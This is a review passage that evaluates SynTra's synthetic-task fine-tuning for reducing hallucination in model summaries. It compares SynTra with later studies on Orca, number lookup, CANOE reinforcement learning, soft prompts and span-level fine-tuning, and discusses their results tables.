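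Matching also flags many terms that the conversation does support. The original Orca's notes had 9.9 ungrounded entities on average, but GPT-4 found nothing unsupported in 53% of the notes. Unless GPT-4 missed a great deal, most of these entities were probably not hallucinations. Yim and colleagues point out that clinical notes use medical jargon that never comes up in the conversation. A patient may mention high blood pressure, and the note may call it hypertension. A summary may also legitimately round numbers, convert their units or add them up, so Katwe and colleagues accept differences of up to 5%, among other allowances. Jones and colleagues mention no such allowances, but they do acknowledge that the software is noisy, since it extracted "rib" from "prescribe". Because of this noise, they did not report how many notes had no ungrounded entities.

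A drop in ungrounded entities could reflect a change of wording. The names task rewards exact copying, so a model trained on it might come to prefer the patient's own words to medical terms. But that would turn ungrounded entities into grounded ones, and the number of grounded entities fell in every trained version. Copying may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Jones and colleagues do not report how many ungrounded entities the human reference notes contain, which would be useful to know. They also give no standard errors for the counts, so it is unclear how much of Orca's drop from 9.9 to 8.0 could be due to chance.

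The table provides some evidence that brevity alone does not lower the judged rate. After full fine-tuning on names alone, Orca's notes contained 7.8 entities instead of 27.1, but GPT-4 found hallucinations in almost as many notes as before.

### Line breaks

Jones and colleagues suggest that reference data help by countering spurious attributes, and they tested this with line breaks. A clinical note with four headed sections would normally contain line breaks, and 88.4% of the original Orca's notes and 83.1% of the original Vicuna's did. The next table shows how adding reference data to the training affected line breaks in the notes.

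| Model | Trained part | Line-break rate, names alone (%) | Line-break rate, with reference data (%) | Judged rate, names alone (%) | Judged rate, with reference data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Postfix | 86.5 | 88.4 | 44.8 | 28.6 |
| Orca | All weights | 16.9 | 77.8 | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna | Postfix | 28.5 | 57.0 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Vicuna | All weights | 22.7 | 82.6 | 66.3 | 50.5 |

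Vicuna's results fit the explanation. Training on names alone removed most of the line breaks. When the reference data was added, many of them came back and the judged hallucination rate fell.

Changes in line breaks cannot explain Orca's results. With the postfix, training on names alone had hardly affected the line breaks, so the reference data had almost nothing to restore, yet the judged rate still fell by 16.2 points. With full fine-tuning, the line-break rate rose by 61 points, but the judged rate did not improve. On search questions, the postfix trained on names alone cut Orca's line-break rate from 12.4% to 6.7%, but the judged rate fell there too.

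Reference data may still counteract other spurious attributes, as Jones and colleagues expect. But in the case with the paper's largest gain, the one attribute they measured was already close to normal, so this explanation depends on attributes they did not measure.

### Llama 2

Jones and colleagues also trained postfixes for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, using reference data and the settings they had chosen for Orca. Without GPT-4's judgments, the evidence consists of overlap scores and entity counts.

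The smaller model's results were similar to Orca's. Its notes had 21.2% fewer ungrounded entities and 6.2% fewer grounded ones, and its overlap scores rose slightly. In the larger model, ungrounded entities fell by 49.1%, but grounded entities fell by 38.1%. Its notes lost an average of 8.6 grounded entities and 7.0 ungrounded ones, although the grounded share still rose from 61.6% to 66.4%. Jones and colleagues call the Llama 2 results comparable to those for Orca and Vicuna. That seems too generous for the larger model, because a clinical note that loses more than a third of its supported details is hard to count as an improvement.

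The larger model's BLEU score on search questions rose from 3.9 to 7.9, while all four overlap scores on meetings fell. Shorter outputs could explain both changes, as well as the loss of detail in the clinical notes. If so, the higher BLEU score is weak evidence that the model hallucinates less.

### The unknown cause of the transfer

These checks do not explain why practice at finding names in a list should improve a clinical note. Jones and colleagues report no results on real documents for postfixes trained on their two rejected tasks, reversing sentences and splicing them. Such results could have shown whether the synthetic task has to provoke something like hallucination or whether any exact task with short answers would work.

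Jones and colleagues wrote in the discussion section of their preprint that they did not know which properties of a synthetic task reduce hallucination. They thought it likely that hallucinations in the names task and on real documents share part of their mechanism, and that identifying the relevant properties would let researchers design synthetic tasks more systematically, perhaps for other faults such as unsafe outputs. The conference version leaves this paragraph out.

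## Later studies of the same ideas

No other research group seems to have published a replication of SynTra, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Later studies have tested parts of the idea with other tasks, models and training methods. The three closest, on number lookup, synthetic questions and soft prompts, do not cite the SynTra paper, so they were probably not designed to check its claims.

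### The same datasets, different training

Later in 2023, Microsoft researchers tested a second version of Orca on the three datasets that SynTra used, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the hallucination rates they reported, in percent.

| Model | Average | MS MARCO | QMSum | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Orca, 13B | 22.74 | 10.40 | 15.16 | 42.65 |
| Second Orca, 13B | 10.97 | 11.50 | 11.74 | 9.66 |
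| Second Orca, 13B, "cautious" system message | 29.00 | 27.90 | 48.94 | 10.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.80 | 3.90 | 3.05 | 1.46 |

These rates are only roughly comparable with SynTra's. The researchers mostly left the system message empty, had the models always pick the most probable next token, and gave GPT-4 different judging instructions. On each dataset, the first Orca's rate was still within five points of the one Jones and colleagues measured, which is some reassurance about SynTra's starting point.

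Almost all of the second Orca's improvement came from the clinical notes, where the rate fell by 33 points. On search questions it rose by about one point. The improvement on clinical notes is probably due to the training data. The developers had GPT-4 write 2,000 doctor-patient conversations and trained the model to summarize them under the same four headings that ACI-Bench uses. This comes close to what Jones and colleagues had suggested, which was to design a separate synthetic task for each real task. But the second Orca also started from a newer base model, Llama 2, and learned from millions of other examples, so nobody can tell how much the 2,000 conversations contributed.

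The "cautious" message, which told the model that it was a cautious assistant that carefully follows instructions, nearly tripled the average hallucination rate. The developers read some of the outputs and found that the message led the model to reason about the text first, extrapolate from it, and then put its conclusions into the summary. These conclusions were often true but not supported by the source. The wording alone probably didn't cause this, because the developers had used the message in training on examples meant to teach careful reasoning. Still, the result shows that a system message can greatly change grounding, and in the opposite direction from what its wording suggests.

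SynTra's figures were typical of small open models in 2023. The best models did better even then, as GPT-4's rate of 2.80% shows, and SynTra's figures don't indicate how the leading models of 2026 perform.

A third Orca model, with 7 billion parameters, followed in 2024. Its developers trained all the weights of the base model Mistral on about 26 million examples, most of them synthetic exercises that AI agents had written from ordinary texts and code. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 21.1% of the new model's summaries, compared with 28.6% for the same base model trained without the new exercises. With 678 summaries, that difference is about three standard errors. Training all the weights on synthetic data can therefore reduce hallucination, at least when the data are very varied and include summarization.

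### Fine-tuning on number lookup

*From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* (Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower task that is much more like finding names in a list. Each prompt contains 85 short lists of number pairs. Given the first number in a pair, the model has to report the second number and which list the pair is in. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do this with about 99% accuracy, so the researchers gave it a harder version in which each entry is labeled with several numbers and the question gives them in a different order.

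Xiong and colleagues trained all the attention layers of Mistral 7B, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, which does not let users choose which weights to train. They then tested the models on questions that each came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst when that document was in the middle. Training on number lookup improved its accuracy by 10.5% when the document was in tenth place. The model trained on number lookup also did better than a version trained on the document questions themselves.

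After the training, neither model's score fell by more than 0.7 points on any of the general tests of knowledge and reasoning. By contrast, when Xiong and colleagues trained Mistral on three other datasets that contained real facts, its score on the TriviaQA test fell by 2.2 to 6.3 points. They suspect that training on facts encourages a model to make things up, a risk that training on lists of numbers avoids.

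These results make SynTra's warning about fine-tuning look less general. The training was also much lighter than SynTra's, with 350 examples for Mistral instead of 100,000 and a tenth of the learning rate. This is consistent with SynTra's settings having been too aggressive for Orca. But Xiong and colleagues did not measure hallucination in summaries, and a model that finds the right document more often can still add unsupported details when it writes at length.

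They also found a way to stop the model from learning irrelevant features of the answers. Some of their prompts included a template with the exact wording of the answer and blanks for the numbers. The model could then predict the wording easily, so training concentrated on the numbers. Models trained with the template generally did better on real questions than those trained without it. The names prompt in SynTra has no such template, so the model had to learn the format along with the names. A template might have removed some of the spurious attributes that SynTra's reference data were supposed to counteract.

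Training on number lookup gave no clear gain when the other 19 documents were relevant to the question but didn't answer it. This limits its usefulness for search, where a system retrieves passages because they look relevant. SynTra's gains on search questions were also small.

### Reinforcement learning on synthetic questions

The closest test of SynTra's main claim is in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, by Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They trained a model's weights on 10,000 synthetic questions, using a method called CANOE, and then tested the model on real summaries.

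Each question starts from a fact, such as the country where someone was born, taken from the public database Wikidata. GPT-4o writes a passage and a question about the fact, and the database supplies the answer. The answer is usually a name or a few words, so a program can check a reply by comparing strings, as in the names task. In half of the examples, Si and colleagues replaced the true answer with a false one before GPT-4o wrote the passage. A model that answers these questions from memory gets them wrong, so it has to rely on the passage.

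They compared CANOE with supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions. Like SynTra, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answer. The next table gives the percentage of outputs in which MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, found every statement supported by the source.

| Model | Task | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | News summaries (XSum) | 64.2 | 62.2 | 74.4 |
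| Llama-3-8B | Text simplification (WikiLarge) | 77.1 | 74.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 55.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | News summaries (XSum) | 63.4 | 55.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Text simplification (WikiLarge) | 57.8 | 51.3 | 86.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 61.2 | 57.2 | 65.2 |

In all six cases, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score and CANOE raised it. Llama's three losses are each small enough to be chance, but Qwen's 8.2-point loss on summaries is almost four standard errors. But supervised fine-tuning made both models better at short questions about passages with false facts. On one such test, Llama's share of exact answers rose from 49.2% to 65.1%. Fully fine-tuned Orca had shown the same pattern.

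CANOE uses reinforcement learning. The model writes seven replies to each question, and a program scores them. Training makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior, much like the second term in SynTra's loss. CANOE applies this penalty to the synthetic questions rather than to separate reference prompts.

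When Si and colleagues trained Llama with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct short answers, it became better at short questions but lost the ability to write longer texts. When asked for a summary, it copied fragments of the source. GPT-4o rated its long outputs 23.5 on average, compared with 64.3 for the original model. Because copied fragments are always grounded in the source, the faithfulness score became meaningless, and Si and colleagues did not report it.

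To fix this, they had the model write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, and then a short answer. The short answer earns a point if it is correct, and the reply earns another if it has the required format. To score the long answer, the program replaces the original passage with it and asks the model the same question again. If the model gives the correct short answer, the long answer earns a point. In an example from the paper, the question is where Super Mario comes from. The long answer "Super Mario originated from Japan" passes because a reader who has only that sentence can answer the question.

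This reward requires a complete sentence that conveys the relevant information correctly, but it does not directly measure hallucination. A long answer that named the right country would still pass if it also gave an invented date. With this reward, GPT-4o's average rating rose to 79.7, and the gain in faithfulness did not come from emptier summaries. Three doctoral students also compared 90 outputs from the original Llama and the CANOE version, and favored CANOE on faithfulness without a loss of quality.

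Whether SynTra's warning about full fine-tuning applies therefore depends on what the training rewards. Even with the same synthetic questions, changing the weights can make hallucination worse or better. SynTra varied which parameters the training could change but always rewarded the one correct list, so it could not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of which parameters changed.

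Si and colleagues tested CANOE with the same instructions as in training, including the request to reason first, but gave the other models different prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the instructions rather than the training. A fairer test would give the original model the same instructions. CANOE's advantage over GPT-4o, which Si and colleagues emphasize, is in the average over all 11 tests, many of which use passages with false facts. On news summaries, GPT-4o scored higher, with 80.7 against 74.4 for the trained Llama.

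The study also partly explains which properties make a synthetic task useful, a question Jones and colleagues left open. Si and colleagues removed one kind of question at a time and replaced it with easier ones. Llama's average faithfulness on the three long tasks rose from 66.6 in the original model to 74.6 with the full mixture. It was 69.7 without the false facts, 70.2 without passages that mix several topics, and 71.7 without questions that require several steps. Each kind seems to help, but the differences between them are too small to rank them with confidence.

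### Soft prompts on newer models

A soft prompt, such as SynTra's postfix, is a set of trainable vectors in the model's input. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B while keeping the models' weights fixed. They placed 40 vectors before the question for Gemma and 128 for Llama.

The study concerns factual errors, since the model answers from memory without a source text. Each of 8,600 training questions has both a correct answer and a plausible false one. The training lowers the probability of the false answer. It mainly rewards "I don't know" at first, then gradually shifts toward rewarding the correct answer. Another 27,000 trivia questions help preserve the model's knowledge. As in SynTra, a further loss term penalizes the model for departing from its original outputs.

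GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table shows the percentage that it considered hallucinated.

| Test | Gemma, original | Gemma, soft prompt | Llama, original | Llama, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 58.0 | 55.0 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.7 | 65.9 | 76.5 | 71.4 |
| WebQuestions | 40.0 | 37.3 | 52.0 | 41.3 |
| MedHallu | 62.0 | 57.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| SimpleQA | 87.2 | 86.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 |

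On average, the rate fell by 2.5 points in Gemma and 3.3 in Llama. Only Llama's drop on WebQuestions exceeds two standard errors. The paper gives 500 questions for most tests, but many of its percentages are possible only with a different number, such as 300, which would make the standard errors larger. The share of correct answers rose in nine of the ten cases, so the models were not simply refusing to answer. The exception was Llama on medical questions, where it gave fewer correct answers and said "I don't know" more often.

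As with SynTra, the result was several small changes and one large improvement. This supports the idea that a few vectors can slightly shift a newer model's behavior. But the training included questions from the datasets used in two of the five tests, and none of it was on an artificial task like the names list, so the result provides little evidence about whether training on such a task transfers to summaries.

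When Siddiqui and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from the original outputs, Gemma's hallucination rate on TruthfulQA was 69.6%, slightly higher than with no soft prompt. The difference could easily be chance, since the comparison used only 217 questions. It is relevant to SynTra's reference data because SynTra's postfix had also done harm in Vicuna without that data.

### Training on real summaries

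Jones and colleagues had ruled out checking real summaries throughout training as too expensive. Huang, Yan and colleagues avoided most of that cost in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) by checking the summaries once, before training. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every passage the source did not support. This produced 111,897 labeled summaries, slightly more examples than a SynTra run uses.

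Huang and colleagues argue that artificial errors often fail to resemble the ones models really make. Their criticism is aimed at methods that deliberately corrupt good summaries, but it applies at least as much to invented names in a list. With real summaries, the training can target the exact words that were wrong. They compared three ways to do this, all using LoRA, the method that SynTra left untested:

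- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training on the unsupported words, so that the model assigns them a lower probability.
- Unlikelihood training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to anything other than those words.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

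The baseline, Llama 3.1 8B trained only on the faithful summaries, scored 4.58 out of 5 for consistency with the source on chat conversations. Gradient ascent raised the score to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and task vector negation to 4.76. Unlikelihood training was the most stable of the three methods. Gradient ascent worked only when the unsupported words had very little weight in training, and more weight could leave the model unable to write coherent text.

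GPT-4o both labeled the training data and gave these scores, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. This is less of a concern because AlignScore, a separate automatic measure, also rose with all three methods. A third measure, BARTScore, mostly fell, but Huang and colleagues consider it unsuitable for models trained in this way. They also acknowledge that they did not establish how reliable GPT-4o's labels are. Training directly against hallucination in summaries is therefore practical now, but it still depends on an automatic judge, which SynTra's training does not.

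Real summaries are not necessarily better training material than synthetic questions. Si and colleagues also trained their two models with SCOPE, an existing method that generates unfaithful examples and teaches the model to prefer faithful ones. They used 10,000 real news articles from XSum, the same as the number of synthetic questions used for CANOE. On new XSum articles, the SCOPE models scored 70.3 and 68.3 for faithfulness, about four points below the models trained with CANOE. The two methods differ in more than their data, and CANOE again had the advantage of its own instructions, but training on synthetic questions worked at least as well as SCOPE on the task SCOPE was trained for.
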